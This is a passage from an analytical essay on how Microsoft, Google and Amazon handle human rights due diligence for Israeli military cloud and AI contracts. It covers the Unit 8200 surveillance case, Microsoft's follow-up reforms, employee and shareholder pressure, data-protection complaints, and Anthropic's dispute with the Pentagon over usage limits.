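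Microsoft left the files closed to protect customer privacy, which is a good reason. If the reporting is right, opening them would also have meant strangers listening to Palestinians' private calls a second time. But privacy does not explain why the first review missed the problem, because the storage in the Netherlands and the AI services were Microsoft's own products and appeared in its own records. Smith credited the Guardian with sources whose information Microsoft "could not access". The article's main contribution was probably to show investigators which account to look at and what to suspect.

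Microsoft also had ways to learn more without reading customer content. It gave IMOD a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but has not published IMOD's answer. A contract could also require a military customer to let an independent auditor with a security clearance check how it uses a sensitive service.

### Staff in Israel

Arab News, summarising the Guardian's reporting from August 2025, wrote that the first review's finding of no evidence had rested on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel, which may partly explain the finding. Senior executives in the United States had since begun to doubt those assurances and were asking whether some employees had felt more loyal to the military than to the company. The Guardian identified several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 and had posted online that they had served in it or were reservists.

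Having served in Unit 8200 does not prove that an employee is deceitful. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) notes that technology companies compete to hire the unit's veterans. As with Google's security-cleared team, secrecy rules may stop employees from telling headquarters what they know. A reviewer who interviews these employees has to check their answers against billing records and emails.

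In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the general manager of Microsoft Israel, would leave at the end of the month. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reported that his departure came after an investigation team flew in to examine the sales department that dealt with Israel's Ministry of Defense (IMOD). It also reported a claim that local management had not been fully open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers from the governance department had also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the subsidiary.

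Globes relied on unnamed sources. Halverson reported in The Seattle Times (*Leader of Microsoft Israel to step down amid probe*) that neither Haimovich nor Microsoft had linked his departure to the investigation. In its announcement, quoted in The National (2026), Microsoft praised the subsidiary's growth under him. A connection between the investigation and his departure is plausible but unconfirmed.

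Globes also reported that headquarters then examined other military units and found use that it considered a breach of its terms. If true, this is more important than one manager's departure. Microsoft's June summary contains no findings about any other unit and does not mention the departures.

### The five follow-up steps

Covington also suggested improvements, which Microsoft combined with its own ideas into five areas of work. Each area corresponds to a gap in due diligence.

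| Microsoft's step | Gap it addresses | What Microsoft left open |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the review of national security deals before signing | Assessing the customer and its purpose while the company can still refuse | What would lead it to refuse a deal |
| Review how it oversees staff with foreign security clearances | Secrecy that may keep knowledge of misuse from headquarters | Which countries, and what cleared staff may report |
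| Review its use policies periodically and re-examine what triggers extra diligence | Repeating the assessment when a war begins or a project changes | The triggers and the timetable |
| Give employees more guidance on acceptable use | Building the rules into everyday sales and engineering | Who makes the final decision on a disputed use |
| Let employees report concerns, anonymously if they wish, through a "Trusted Technology Review" | Hearing of misuse before a newspaper does | How people outside the company can raise concerns about such use |

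The third step matters most for a supplier whose customer goes to war after signing. Microsoft wrote that it had found room to strengthen its diligence in conflict-affected areas, and that its human rights team was re-examining the triggers. This was the closest Microsoft came to conceding that its process had not responded adequately to the war. In October 2025, Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) pointed out that Microsoft had never disclosed whether it carried out heightened due diligence on its Israeli business, despite years of warnings. Eight months later, the summary still did not settle whether it had done so.

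The second step might have helped the first review if it lets cleared employees tell someone at headquarters about their concerns. The fifth step was already running when Microsoft published the summary. An engineer who noticed that a customer's "cybersecurity" project consisted mainly of audio files would now have somewhere to report it.

In a letter of 7 May 2026, EFF and other groups asked Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings. The document Microsoft released a month later does not give the number of interviews, the period under review or the number of subscriptions the company disabled. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) stressed that nobody had examined the military data itself. No Azure for Apartheid, the campaign group to which Nasr belongs, dismissed the document as "no meaningful update", according to The Canary, an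 outlet sympathetic to the campaign. The group is right that the document adds nothing meaningful on the facts of the case, but its dismissal is less fair to the reforms, since a serious review before signing could prevent a repetition.

That is hard to judge without deadlines. The only future date in the summary is for staff training, which will cover the new reporting channel in the financial year that began in July 2026. For everything else, Microsoft promises updates in its annual human rights report.

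Microsoft also does not mention remedy for the people whose calls the unit recorded, or say whether it believes it contributed to the harm or was only directly linked to it. If its engineers did help design a separate area for an intelligence unit that was moving most of its data there, the case that Microsoft contributed is strong. Its best reply is that its leaders did not know the purpose and that it offers similar protection to banks and retailers. Microsoft could not easily identify the people affected without opening the files, but it could still say whether it believes it contributed to the harm, and why.

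### Microsoft's defence of the relationship

Microsoft says it has a "standard commercial relationship" with IMOD, under the same terms as any customer. This is a weak defence of the sale, since even an ordinary contract with an army at war calls for extra diligence. The standard terms do make the contract itself much easier to defend, because they banned mass surveillance and allowed Microsoft to act.

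Microsoft acknowledges one exception to its usual terms. In the weeks after 7 October 2023, it gave the Israeli government limited emergency support to help rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. Rescuing hostages has a strong humanitarian claim, but Microsoft has not described the requests or explained how it protected civilians in Gaza. The company was able to vet individual military requests during a crisis, and it could have done something similar for the largest new storage and AI orders that followed.

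Cyber defence, the other part of Microsoft's case, protects hospitals and banks as well as ministries, and even a strict reading of the UNGPs would not require Microsoft to stop providing it. But Microsoft also said its relationship with Unit 8200 was based on cybersecurity, and a supplier cannot rely on that description when the customer both defends networks and intercepts calls.

### What the suspension achieved

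Microsoft cut off the unit 50 days after the article, and by then the archive had apparently gone. AFP's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025) reports Microsoft's December 2025 response to a complaint before Ireland's data regulator. Microsoft said that the customer had chosen to transfer its data in August and that this had not impeded the investigation. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the military planned to move the calls to AWS. Amazon did not answer when the newspaper asked whether it knew of the plan, and nobody has publicly confirmed that the recordings arrived there.

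Berger recounts that Israeli military officials told local media they had backed up the data and that their operations had suffered no damage, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that the unit had lost large-scale data processing and AI analysis tools, and that moving to another provider would take time. The suspension therefore probably caused some disruption, but there is no public evidence that it ended the surveillance or that the military lost any recordings.

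Withdrawing services may also have reduced Microsoft's influence. Globes reported in May 2026 that defence computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. Both sides reportedly wanted to renew the contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. If this is right, a customer that lost services for breaking the rules has moved some of its work to suppliers that reportedly promised never to suspend it.

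Refusing still served a purpose, although a salesman could cite this episode as proof that it is pointless. Microsoft's responsibility under the UNGPs covers its own involvement, which it reduced, and it showed that a large cloud company can enforce its terms against an army at war. Berger sees a risk that security agencies will stop relying on foreign companies that can cut them off, and finds it unclear where an objection to surveillance would end, and whether it would extend to Word and Excel.

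Withdrawal can also harm people who have nothing to do with the abuse. In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported second-hand that Microsoft's restrictions were complicating the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan man accused of joining the 7 October attacks. He had asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings. Although the report is thin, the risk is real because an intelligence archive may contain evidence of crimes by either side.

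Freezing the archive in August would have preserved the evidence, but Microsoft would have been holding a state's intelligence files against that state's will on the basis of a newspaper article. A contract could provide for a milder measure, such as preserving account logs and pausing new uploads as soon as the company receives a credible allegation, but none of Microsoft's five steps includes such a measure.

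Microsoft still says it does not monitor its customers' workloads, for reasons of data protection. It gave this answer in December 2026 after campaigners complained to the Dutch data regulator about an Israeli permit app for Palestinians that they say runs on Azure, according to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026). As in 2025, the technical records behind the allegation came from whistleblowers.

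## Who is demanding stronger diligence, and what pushes against it

No regulator enforces the UNGPs, so how closely a company examines a military customer depends largely on who is pressing it. At Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the pressure has come from employees, shareholders, rights groups and people filing complaints under data protection law. Some want the companies to vet their customers more carefully, while others want them to stop selling to the Israeli military altogether.

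### Employees

No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign of technology workers and activists, wants Google and Amazon to drop Project Nimbus. No Azure for Apartheid wants Microsoft to end its contracts with the Israeli military and government, disclose all its ties to them and protect employees who speak out. Due diligence is not the main demand of either campaign, because both have already decided that the companies should not serve this customer.

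In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins in New York and Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Google dismissed about 50 people, by the campaign's count. Google said that everyone it dismissed had helped disrupt its offices, but the campaign replied that some were bystanders.

Microsoft faced a similar protest in August 2025, two weeks after the Guardian's article on Unit 8200. Workers, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at its headquarters in Redmond, and some protesters got into the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed four employees, citing serious breaches of company policy and safety concerns. A year later, the organisers were still calling on the company to cut its ties with the Israeli military (KIRO 7, *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*,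 2026).

A company can reasonably dismiss someone for occupying an executive's office, whatever the cause, but it also relies on employees to report misuse. Employees had raised the risks since 2024, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement from a coalition of mostly faith-based investors. The coalition thinks the dismissals look retaliatory and may deter others from reporting harm. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft sought the FBI's help over the protests, flagged internal emails containing words such as "Gaza" and deleted some internal posts. If that is right, an engineer with doubts about a military account might hesitate to use even Microsoft's anonymous reporting channel.

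Employees have had some effect at Microsoft, whose first review followed complaints from staff and the public. Google and Amazon have kept the Nimbus contract, which reportedly bars them from suspending service, so their managers could not easily meet the protesters' demands even if they agreed with them.

### Investors

In July 2025, 59 Microsoft shareholders made a more modest request. They filed a proposal that the board publish a report "assessing the effectiveness" of the company's human rights due diligence. The report would cover how well Microsoft prevents, identifies and addresses customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services that violates human rights or humanitarian law. The board could omit proprietary information, and the proposal would not require Microsoft to end any contract.

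The proposal won 26.34 per cent of the vote in December 2025, according to *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, an entry in the database of PRI, a UN-supported investor network. The lead filer, a Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, refiled it in 2026 with 55 other shareholders. Together they hold more than $300 million in shares, almost four times as much as the 2025 group. That is about a hundredth of one per cent of a company worth some $3 trillion, so the outcome depends on how the large funds vote. The vote is due on 8 December 2026, and even a majority would not bind the board, which could decline the request.

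Microsoft's board argued in 2025 that the report was unnecessary because the company was "already doing what the proposal seeks". In the proxy statement sent to shareholders before the vote, Microsoft listed regular impact assessments, contract terms against abusive use, consultation with vulnerable groups and annual reporting. It had also commissioned independent assessments of the whole company and of generative AI. This is a substantial programme, but the shareholders had asked how well it works, and most of the list only describes what Microsoft does.

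The board cited outside evaluations as evidence of effectiveness. When it responded to other proposals that year, Microsoft relied on the assessments it undergoes as a member of the Global Network Initiative. These assessments cover freedom of expression and privacy. They might reveal a surveillance problem, but at best they only partly test what a customer does in a war.

The proxy statement gives more detail about Saudi Arabia, where another group of shareholders had questioned a planned data centre. Microsoft wrote that it carries out heightened due diligence in certain places and had hired independent human rights experts to assess the Saudi project. In risky locations, it may withhold facial recognition or limit access for higher-risk customers. Microsoft can therefore already restrict a sale before anyone reports an abuse, and it could explain whether it did so for the Israeli military.

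An earlier shareholder campaign led Microsoft to hire the law firm Foley Hoag to study its sales to US police and immigration agencies. *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, an investor briefing from 2025, summarises the firm's report, which dates from June 2023, four months before the war in Gaza began. Foley Hoag found no direct evidence that Microsoft's products had caused or contributed to harm, but it found that staff did not typically follow a formal procedure for identifying human rights risks. One of its 23 recommendations was that Microsoft consider assessing its relationships with military agencies, including their effects on minorities. According to the briefing, Microsoft had not publicly confirmed that it did so.

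The 2025 proposal did not pass, but it may have contributed to changes at Microsoft. The company told shareholders about its new reporting channel and further due diligence steps in its *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025), filed a month before the vote. The Guardian's reporting and the outside review also put pressure on Microsoft to make such changes, so the proposal was at most partly responsible.

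Investors refiled their shareholder proposal because they still had no report on the effectiveness of Microsoft's human rights due diligence (HRDD). *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft's Summary-of-Findings Report*, from Investor Advocates for Social Justice, commends Microsoft for publishing its June 2026 summary but objects that it covered one customer unit, and that journalists had found the misuse before Microsoft did. The investors also wanted Microsoft to examine its other government customers, including US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Microsoft does not believe that ICE uses its cloud for mass surveillance, although some employees have filed internal ethics reports about it.

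The filers overstate their evidence in one place. In the 2026 proposal, as published by IPJC, a Catholic peace and justice centre, they claim Microsoft confirmed that it had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians. Microsoft had confirmed only "elements" of the Guardian's reporting.

Other investors object to such proposals altogether. JLens, an investor network affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that fights antisemitism, called the 2025 proposal "clearly politically-motivated". It was also concerned that a major proxy advisory firm, which advises funds on how to vote, had supported the proposal. According to ADL, the proposal was aligned with the boycott movement against Israel and would have singled out that conflict for diligence. The filers put Israel first and gave it the most space, but they also cited Chinese police surveillance in Xinjiang, and the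 report they wanted would have covered every customer. The filers in 2026 include members of the Jewish Investor Network.

Supporters of the proposal are encouraged by a vote at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. They report that 56 per cent of investors other than insiders voted for a human rights impact assessment there. Because the figure excludes insiders' votes, it does not mean that the Palantir proposal passed.

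Shareholders may soon find it harder to use this route. The US Securities and Exchange Commission is moving to end federal oversight of shareholder proposals, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026). Microsoft has promised to keep accepting proposals through 2027. After that, investors might need a company's permission to put a critical proposal to a vote.

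### Fixing the contract or ending it

Rights groups disagree about what diligence should lead to. Human Rights Watch and five partner organisations wrote to Microsoft the day after it cut off services to one military unit, and published the letter in October 2025. They called the decision a positive step and asked Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with the Israeli military and other authorities, suspend any service that was contributing to abuses, and end the relationship in those cases. The groups that wrote in May 2026, including EFF, wanted the investigation's findings. Under this approach, Microsoft would first establish which services do harm and then act on what it finds.

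Francesca Albanese is the UN special rapporteur on human rights in the Palestinian territories, an independent expert appointed by the UN Human Rights Council. In 2025 she argued that companies including Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, IBM and Palantir would have withdrawn if they had carried out proper due diligence, Computer Weekly reported. On this view, years of further assessment would only delay a decision the companies should already have made.

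The two positions differ partly over whether a supplier can separate the harmful work from the rest. Human Rights Watch's procedure allows a service that contributes to no abuse, such as storing a hospital's patient records. Albanese treats the occupation itself as unlawful, as the International Court of Justice advised in July 2024, so in her view a supplier that helps administer it cannot make the business acceptable by removing one surveillance project. Her argument is strong for the permit system and military intelligence, which are central to controlling the occupied population, but weaker for storing an Israeli hospital's records or protecting a bank from hackers.

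They also differ over how much a supplier can learn. A company that cannot see how an army uses its services may never get the proof that a gradual approach requires. *Google and Amazon: Acknowledged Risks, and Ignored Responsibilities* criticises the two companies for acting as though they need not do anything until outsiders produce definitive proof of a violation. It concedes that conclusive public evidence has not emerged for every company. But due diligence is meant to address risks, and Google's staff had identified serious ones before the company signed.

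The UNGPs do not settle the dispute, but under the commentary on Principle 19, the more severe the abuse, the sooner a company needs to see change if it is to stay. An army that accepts an independent audit gives its supplier a reason to stay. If, after credible reports of grave abuse, the army refuses to explain what an intelligence unit does with a service, the supplier has little left to try. So for the most dangerous services, the case for ending the contract is convincing well before anyone can prove how the army used a particular file.

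Some campaigners set the threshold lower. On 7 December 2026 a coalition of legal and human rights groups sent Microsoft a second warning, which they announced in Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). They demanded an independent investigation into all of Microsoft's Israeli government contracts that may be contributing to serious violations, and an end to any service "potentially contributing" to them. "Potentially" is so broad that Microsoft would probably have to end most of its work for the Israeli government before the investigation reported.

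Others would restrict AI according to how it is used. In Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), organisations and individuals called on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. This rule would apply to every army, which answers the complaint that campaigners single out Israel. But it would be hard to apply to a translation service, because an analyst can use the same transcript to select a target or to warn of an ambush.

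Privacy International's *Big Tech’s bind with military and intelligence agencies* warns that terms of service and ethical principles will not keep technology companies from becoming complicit in abuses, because agreements with intelligence agencies are hard to govern by design. Microsoft's experience partly supports this. Its terms did not prevent the reported surveillance, but they did let the company cut off the unit.

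### Complaints and legal liability

Data protection law lets campaigners turn to a regulator with power to demand records, which a shareholder vote cannot do. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's regulator about Microsoft's handling of Israeli surveillance data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR covers data that a company handles through its European business, wherever the people concerned live, so it can protect a Palestinian in Gaza whose calls were stored on a server in the Netherlands. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

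Microsoft's natural defence is that it was only a "processor", storing data on the military's instructions while the military decided what to collect and why. A processor has fewer duties under the GDPR, but it must still keep the data secure and tell the customer if it believes an instruction breaks the law. Microsoft's liability may therefore depend largely on what its engineers understood about the files.

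The Dutch complaint concerns the permit app, Al Munasseq. The campaigners say that part of Rolling Stone, the army's population database, runs on Azure too. The app raises a different problem from the intercepted calls because its users hand over the data themselves, although someone who needs a permit to reach a job or a hospital can hardly refuse.

Both complaints have limits. A privacy regulator can examine how Microsoft handled personal data, but not whether an airstrike was lawful. The customer can also move the data elsewhere, as the Israeli military reportedly did.

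Campaigners also warn of liability for complicity in war crimes. The coalition that wrote in December 2026 had sent its first letter a year earlier as formal notice that Microsoft's contracts may contribute to atrocities. Such a letter doesn't prove the underlying crimes, but it makes it harder for executives to plead ignorance later, and what an accused accomplice knew is often decisive in court. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a research organisation, plays down the deterrent effect. IHRB notes that large companies have lawyers to defend them, and considers it more important whether they meet international standards.

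The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (2024) turns parts of the UNGPs into binding duties for large companies, but it probably does not cover how militaries use the AI and cloud services they buy. The duties apply to a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities", which downstream includes only the distribution, transport and storage of products on the company's behalf. What a customer does with a product falls outside that definition. The directive also excludes the distribution of weapons and other export-controlled products once a government has authorised the export.

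EU lawmakers narrowed the directive further in December 2025. They agreed to limit it to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with that turnover inside the EU. They also removed a common EU rule on civil liability and delayed the duties until 2029. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are large enough to remain covered. A lawyer could argue that running a data centre for an intelligence unit is part of a provider's own operations, not just the customer's activity, but no court has yet ruled on this argument. For now, the GDPR is the more promising route for people the military has surveilled.

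### Governments that refuse limits

Campaigners push suppliers to restrict military customers, but some governments penalise suppliers that try. Anthropic asked the US Department of Defense for assurances that its AI model Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a company from defence work.

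On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

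The appeals court's reasoning is a serious problem for heightened due diligence. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Under the UNGPs, a supplier is supposed to have and use that kind of influence over a customer. Israel also treated supplier influence as a security risk when it demanded that Google and Amazon give up the right to suspend service.

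Anthropic's conditions were narrower than the UNGPs, which protect foreigners under surveillance as much as Americans. A company that is willing to fight over contract terms is also not necessarily open about its diligence. Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026 about the military use of their technology. OpenAI replied within a week, but Anthropic had not responded by the time Amnesty published OpenAI's reply.

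Competition adds to the pressure against stronger diligence, as the Israeli military's reported move from Microsoft to its rivals showed. Microsoft has warned of a "race to the bottom" among cloud companies entering difficult markets. Its remedy is the Trusted Cloud Principles, under which it and other large providers promise to keep consistent human rights standards as they compete. If providers jointly refused to sell certain services to armies without safeguards, a supplier would gain much less by being less careful than its rivals. But the principles deal mainly with government access to data and have not led to such a refusal.

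Governments also object on principle. Voters can remove a defence minister but not the head of a cloud company, and an executive in Seattle knows little about the threats another country faces. If suppliers can veto military decisions, a few private companies gain power over war and peace that nobody elected them to hold. This is a good objection to a company withdrawing a service in the middle of an operation because it dislikes the policy.

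Advocates of stronger diligence reply that a company that refuses a sale is deciding only its own involvement, since the government can still build the system itself or buy it elsewhere. Under the UNGPs, a company must respect human rights whether or not a state meets its own duties, and a war crime is still unlawful when an elected government commits it. The appeal to voters is also weakest where an army rules people who cannot vote. Palestinians in Gaza and most in the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections, so they have no say over the ministers who decide how the army uses its cloud services.

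Much of the disagreement is about when a supplier sets its limits. A government has good reason to fear a supplier that can switch off a system during a war. This danger does not arise if the supplier states its limits before signing, because the government can still choose another supplier. The Pentagon also refused limits stated before signing.
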